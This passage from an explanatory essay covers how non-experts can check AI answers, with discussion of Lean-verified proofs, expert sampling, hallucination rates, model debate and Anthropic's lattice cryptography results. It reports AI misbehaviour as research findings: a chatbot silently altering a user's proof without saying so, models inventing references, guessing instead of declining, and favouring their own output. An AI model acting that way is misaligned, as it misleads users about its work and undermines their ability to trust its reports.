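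Length can be misleading too. In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People had more confidence in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least in answers shown with only a statement of how sure the model was. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the measure used in the table, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

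People had much less confidence in a model's answers when they began with "I am not sure" than when they began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which this wording matched the model's own probabilities, they found that people were better at recognising which answers were right. Expressions of doubt could therefore be a useful sign if developers made them match the model's chance of being right.

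Signs of expertise often do not carry over to AI systems. *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues, lists 13 kinds of failure in language models. Cardiff Metropolitan University's summary of the work, *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), describes a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not the model has a reliable basis.

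A user can ask a model how sure it is, but the reply may overstate how likely the answer is to be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. All the models were more confident in answers presented as their own, and this confidence matched their accuracy less well. A tendency to flatter the user is probably not the main cause, since it should have made the models favour the user's answers. The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right.

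### Citations and consistency

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trust a chatbot's answer significantly more when it comes with citations. But citations don't show that an answer rests on good sources, because a model can produce references that look real and are not. When Collins asked an early version of ChatGPT who he was, it attributed six books to him. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. A referee later reported that a newer version did not make these mistakes.

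A scholar who invents a reference risks their reputation, so readers have some reason to assume that a scholar's references exist. A chatbot has no career to lose, although its developer may suffer if users notice invented references. Even a real reference may not support the claim, as Brink's quotations about AZT showed, so a citation is useful mainly to a reader who opens it. Orchard and Lodoen worry that people will open sources less often because a chatbot has already found and summarised the information for them. Sorting through sources is also one way people learn to judge which are credible.

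A chatbot is easier to test for contradictions than a person, because a user can ask it the same question in many separate conversations. A person will usually remember their first answer and repeat it. If the chatbot's answers differ in substance, at least some of them must be wrong, and the user has good reason to doubt them all.

But consistent answers can be wrong. The viXra chatbots gave answers with much the same meaning each time Collins and colleagues repeated the exercise, because they drew on the same ten papers. Repeating a question can reveal random errors, but not errors that come from the model's sources or instructions.

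### Whether skill with people helps with AI

None of these experiments tested whether people who are good at judging human experts are also good at judging AI systems. There is some indirect evidence that they would be. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, surprising advice lost about as much credibility coming from an AI system as from a nurse. Everett and colleagues conclude from research in psychology that people make the same quick judgements of competence and character about AI that they make about one another. Someone who examines human experts carefully may therefore do the same with a chatbot.

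But people also carry over their mistakes in judging advice. The participants in Landrum's experiment marked down accurate advice because it was surprising, whether it came from a person or an AI system. This shows that they applied similar standards to both, but it doesn't show that those standards worked for either.

Many signs of expertise work because they are hard for a person to fake, which is the main reason to expect them to carry over poorly to AI systems. A language model can easily produce fluent, long and well-referenced answers, whether or not they are true. Someone who has learned to rely on such signs could even do worse with AI than someone who ignores them, much as close reading misled the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study.

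Experience with AI may not be enough to correct this. In Landrum and colleagues' survey, 29% of participants had never used AI that generates text or images. Those with more experience tended to rate all the sources as more competent, including the human nurse, which suggests that they had become more trusting but not more selective.

Opening a source, looking up who runs a service, and comparing past answers with what turned out to be true should work in much the same way for a chatbot as for a person. Judging expertise by how knowledgeable someone sounds probably carries over much less well.

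Researchers could test whether the skill carries over by giving the same people two tasks. In the first, participants would read statements by human experts who disagree about questions with known answers, and estimate how likely each expert is to be right. In the second, they would do the same for a mix of right and wrong AI answers to other questions in the same fields. If the skill carries over, people who do well on the first task should also do well on the second, even after the researchers control for how much each person knows about the subject.

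Such a study would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the two scores. It should be large enough to detect a correlation that small because short tests are unreliable. If half the variation in each score came from luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. The researchers could also teach lateral reading to a randomly chosen half of the participants before the second task, to see whether a method designed for judging websites also helps people judge AI answers.

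## Checking an AI system's answer without knowing the subject

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who judged a model's answers by reading them did only slightly better than guessing. Other checks don't depend on how an answer reads, and the best of them is to test the answer itself. Where that is impossible, a user can have an expert check a sample of answers, look up the model's measured error rates, ask a second model, or get two models to argue. These checks are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, though an expert's check of a good sample of answers to the right questions can be more informative than a badly chosen test.

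### Answers that anyone can test

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few people could work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 does. Computer code is often like this. A club treasurer who cannot write a spreadsheet formula for late fees can try a chatbot's formula on ten old bills and see whether the fees come out right. This only shows that the formula works on those ten, so the treasurer should include awkward cases, such as a bill paid on the due date. Users can also check dated predictions without expertise if they collect enough of them, just as they would to judge a human expert's track record.

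Even some claims in advanced mathematics can be tested this way. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its researchers had used a Claude model to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages that was meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the attack significantly weakens HAWK. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic estimates that recovering a secret key for the version called HAWK-256 now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. Users can generate fresh HAWK-256 keys and run the attack on them, and someone who understands none of the mathematics can see whether it recovers a key.

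An outsider can't check the attack on the larger versions of HAWK by running it, and has to rely on other people's reading of the argument. Anthropic's estimate of the steps needed to break HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many for anyone to carry out. HAWK's designers gave the best evidence, because they had good reason to defend their scheme but withdrew it. Qtonic Quantum points out that they did so 17 hours after the public announcement, but had known about the attack since June.

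### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can now write many proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The best-known program for this is Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually takes too many steps for a person to do by hand. The part of the program that does the checking is kept small so that people can audit it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that formal checking makes it possible to believe a proof that a model wrote unsupervised, because nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

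Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the statement means the same thing as the claim in the announcement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists ways the meaning can change in translation, such as leaving out a condition or using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) where the problem calls for integers, which can be negative. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and some familiar rules of arithmetic no longer hold.

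A formal statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. If a model accidentally wrote an impossible condition like this into a theorem about fluids, Lean would accept the proof even though the theorem wouldn't apply to any fluid.

A large release of AI-written mathematics shows how often the formal statement and the announcement can differ. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its models, many of them with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post on how to interpret such code, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). In one of those papers OpenAI claims a proof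 of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main result" would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises Buzzard's criteria for accepting a computer-checked proof of an important result:

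1. The formal statement matches a version that mathematicians already trust.
2. The code compiles without problems.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one announced.
4. A second, independent checking program accepts the proof.

The fourth guards against mistakes in Lean itself, which Buzzard notes has had at least one bug of this kind. Non-experts can't compare the statements, but they can find out whether somebody outside the company has. Comparing them is much less work for an expert than reading the proof, because a theorem with a hundred-page proof may take only a few lines to state.

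Even when the statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Anyone can see the mistake by setting x to 0, which gives 1 in the original and −1 in the rewritten version. They asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, and it wrote a correct proof using (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead, without mentioning the change. Lean accepted that proof, which shows that the theorem is true but not that the user's argument was sound.

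Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one step in the paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean version needs five. This difference is important to mathematicians who want to reuse the step, but much less so to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since the Lean code proves that it is.

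The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". DeMillo and Lipton argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that mass-produced proofs nobody reads do not add to human understanding. Both objections may be right, but neither gives a non-expert much reason to doubt a checked theorem. Non-experts have to appeal to some authority anyway, and a small program that many people have inspected is an unusually good one.

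### Having an expert check a sample

Most questions people ask a chatbot are on subjects like tax, illness or the law, where no program can check the answer. An organisation that relies on many such answers can ask an expert to check a random sample of them.

If the expert finds no errors in 30 randomly chosen answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. A model that was wrong 10% of the time would get all 30 right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the check only rules out rates much above 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. When the expert finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so 300 answers without an error would lower it to 1%. One error in 30 would raise it to about 15%.

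A small sample is therefore useful for detecting a bad system but not for showing that a system is safe. If one answer in 100 contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 30 will miss it about three times in four. Someone who pays an accountant to check five of a chatbot's answers and learns that all are right still can't rule out an error rate of 45%.

The limit applies only to questions like those in the sample. Thirty correct answers about tax on salaries are little evidence of how accurate the system is on inheritance tax, and the figures may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. The answers also need to be chosen at random. An expert who is sent only the answers that looked doubtful will probably find a higher error rate than the system's overall rate, and one who is sent only the short answers may find a lower one.

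Experts also make mistakes when checking answers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist from the same specialty rated the same criticisms. The two agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, though the scientists worked quickly, spending 469 hours in total, or less than ten minutes per criticism. When an expert marks an answer wrong, it is therefore worth asking why, especially if the decision is important.

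### Using measured error rates

People who can't arrange their own sample can look for someone else's. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. Out of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm reports the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, which it calls the hallucination rate.

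The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two Google models, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The table shows what these rates would mean if each model knew the answers to 60 questions out of 100, an invented figure that makes the models comparable.

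| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 97% |

If a model rarely guesses, the fact that it answered is good evidence that the answer is right. Few human experts have a known rate of guessing.

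The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not the chance that any given answer is wrong. A model that knew 95 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59% of the rest would give about three wrong answers, as would a model that knew only 20 and guessed on 4% of the rest. The first would be more useful, so a listener needs to know both how often a model is right and how often it guesses.

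A general test score may also be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The tasks came from one organisation, so a law firm might find the opposite. The best record to look for is one on work as close as possible to the user's own.

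### Asking a second model

Asking another chatbot the same question is quick and inexpensive, but it helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree they are right 64 / 68 = 94% of the time. If they share more mistakes and are both wrong on 12% of questions, they agree on 84% of questions, and when they agree they are right 72 / 84 = 86% of the time, only six percentage points more than one model alone.

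Measurements suggest that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This makes one leading model less useful as a check on another.

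Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in criticisms of scientific papers. They paired criticisms by different reviewers and counted how often both made the same point about the same part of the paper. This happened in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3% from two human reviewers, and 5% from one of each. Most of the criticisms were correct, so the comparison does not directly measure shared errors. But it suggests that three AI systems give much less varied advice than three people, and that someone who has consulted one AI system gains more by asking a person than by asking another AI system.

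Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so the user knows to check further. The models in the example would disagree on 32% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 16% if they shared errors as described. An organisation could send every disagreement to its expert, as long as it kept a separate random sample for estimating the error rate.

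The user should ask the second model the question in a fresh conversation, without showing it the first answer. Otherwise the second model may just go along with that answer, and its agreement would add as little evidence as a follower's agreement with a guru.

### Letting two models argue

A user can judge a debate between two models told to defend opposite answers, instead of asking each model for its own answer. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

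*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports encouraging results from an early test in which AI models debated questions about a story the judge was not allowed to read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so the judge had premises that could be checked without expertise. Such premises are less readily available in most real disputes.

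In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and science questions, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When the judge and the debaters had the same information and the debaters were only better at reasoning, the results were mixed.

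The second situation is closer to that of a non-expert listening to physicists. Debate is good at bringing out what a document says, which may be what a juror needs to know. But hearing both sides won't necessarily help someone who can't follow either side's calculation.

Later work tested people who already had strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, either after a debate between two AI systems or after talking with one AI adviser. Judgements were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate. People with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptics who had started out wrong improved by 4.7%. Levy would expect the sceptics to gain less than the others, but they still gained more than he would expect from giving them better evidence about the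 experts.

A user who tries this should ask each model for quotations and figures they can look up, and should give little weight to which model sounds more convincing, because both can argue fluently for a false answer when asked.

### AI as a judge of experts

If people find it hard to judge experts, an AI system might do it for them. Kim and colleagues' study is one of the most careful tests of this idea, because specialists rated each criticism of a paper separately. A criticism counted as fully positive if it was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. The specialists also named the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

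| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

All three models did better than the worst human reviewer, and GPT-5.2 made more valuable criticisms than even the best one. The AI reviewers could list at most five points per paper, which may have made them look better, since every minor comment about wording lowers a human reviewer's average. Newer models may well do better.

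But the best human reviewers were right more often, which matters a great deal to non-experts because they are less able to spot mistakes. A scientist who receives five criticisms from an AI system, one of them mistaken, can usually ignore that one and use the other four. A journalist checking the same scientist's paper might print the mistaken one. Many of the errors arose because the models lacked information about what was normal in a particular specialty, the kind of knowledge Collins says people pick up from colleagues.

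Another study, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI judges may resemble well-informed outsiders more than specialists. Computer scientists compared reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions. An AI judge agreed with the scientists' preferences in 65% of 60 comparisons when the questions were only close to their own fields, and in 57% of 75 when they had written the questions themselves on topics they knew very well. This gap could easily be due to chance, but in a follow-up the scientists were also more likely to defer to the AI judge on questions outside their closest specialty. If people with doctorates do this in a neighbouring field, laypeople will probably do it more.

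The experts often disagreed with one another too. In a larger set of comparisons, two of them gave the same verdict only 55% of the time, so an AI judge could hardly have agreed with them all.

AI judges may also favour their own work. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people and struggled to pick out the key findings in research. Someone who asks a chatbot to choose between its own advice and a doctor's should therefore expect bias. It would be better to ask a different model and to remove anything that shows who wrote which.

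Experts can improve an AI judge by explaining how they reach their verdicts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists, turned their reasoning into written standards and built AI judges to apply them to AI-generated news reports. The judges' ratings of source quality were much closer to the experts' than those of ordinary models. Most of the team works for Forum AI, which developed the method. They argue that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", and by that standard their method still needs independent testing.

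For now, AI systems seem more useful for finding evidence about experts than for judging them. Much of Weinel's work in the AZT case was searching for papers, counting them and reading their conclusions, which a chatbot can do in minutes. The user can then open the two or three sources that matter most. Bastounis and colleagues worked this way when they asked ChatGPT to compare one step of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code. In under four minutes, it pointed to the lines where four derivatives had become five. They had told it they suspected a mismatch, which might have encouraged it to invent one, but they could check the lines themselves.

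### The lattice cryptography results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack that uses a quantum computer. The attack concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US agency NIST chose to protect data from quantum computers. Browsers and messaging apps already use ML-KEM. Some news outlets ran headlines about a crack in quantum-proof encryption. A reader who knew no cryptography would have had several claims to judge.

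The first is that the attack works mathematically. The computation needed for earlier attacks grows roughly exponentially with the degree n, which measures the size of one part of the system. The computation needed for the new attack grows much more slowly, roughly like n^(log n). Doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply 2ⁿ by 2²⁵⁶ but n^(log₂ n) by only 2¹⁷. Anthropic published proofs that Lean had checked, so a non-expert can accept that the mathematics is right.

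As with OpenAI's papers, somebody still has to compare the Lean statements with the published ones. Richard DeMillo makes this point in *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), on his site Number 10, and links to a document on "departures" in Anthropic's files. A careful reader would therefore trust the theorems checked in Lean more than the text of the papers.

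Anthropic never made the second claim, that the attack endangers encryption in use today, and Lean could not have checked it. Nobody can test it by running the attack, because no quantum computer is nearly large enough. The best evidence comes from specialists. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), says that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The slower growth helps only at enormous values of n, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components, which greatly increases the computation the new attack needs.

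Several of the group's members had about two weeks with the results, which Anthropic shared with them on 16 November. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts, so it has no track record as a group. The panel also used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost. This is not much of a worry, because the estimate would have to be wrong by an astronomical factor to change the conclusion.

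Other specialists agreed. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits recommends no immediate action in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), and warns that people who rush to replace their keys may make a mistake that exposes their data. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

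These opinions are only partly independent, because everyone read the same four papers. NIST also has an interest in defending standards that it chose. But Anthropic also said that there was no practical danger, even though it sells AI models and gains from making their discoveries sound important. Anthropic's earlier claim about HAWK had also held up well enough for the designers to withdraw their scheme.

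A reader who relied on the first expert to comment would have got a more alarming picture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about the attack in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), before the paper was out. He said the attack seemed impractical but concluded that some of the main forms of "post-quantum" cryptography did not deserve the name. After Anthropic released the paper, he added that the computation required also rises exponentially with the number of components, as Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The practical effect might therefore depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth. Aaronson is a leading authority on quantum computing and corrected himself promptly, but the episode is still a good reason to wait a day or two before acting on anyone's reaction to a result they have not yet read.

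The hardest question is whether somebody will make the attack practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic says its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice has fallen. Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards, so NIST's statement after three days is better evidence about the present than about the next twenty years. The specialists do not have a probability for a practical attack, so none of the checks can give a non-expert one.

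What to do depends on how long the information must stay secret. Someone who uses a messaging app has no reason to change anything. A hospital or ministry that must protect its records for decades should keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort than the new attack requires. It also has more reason to follow the group's advice to combine two methods that rest on different mathematics, so its records stay safe if one fails.
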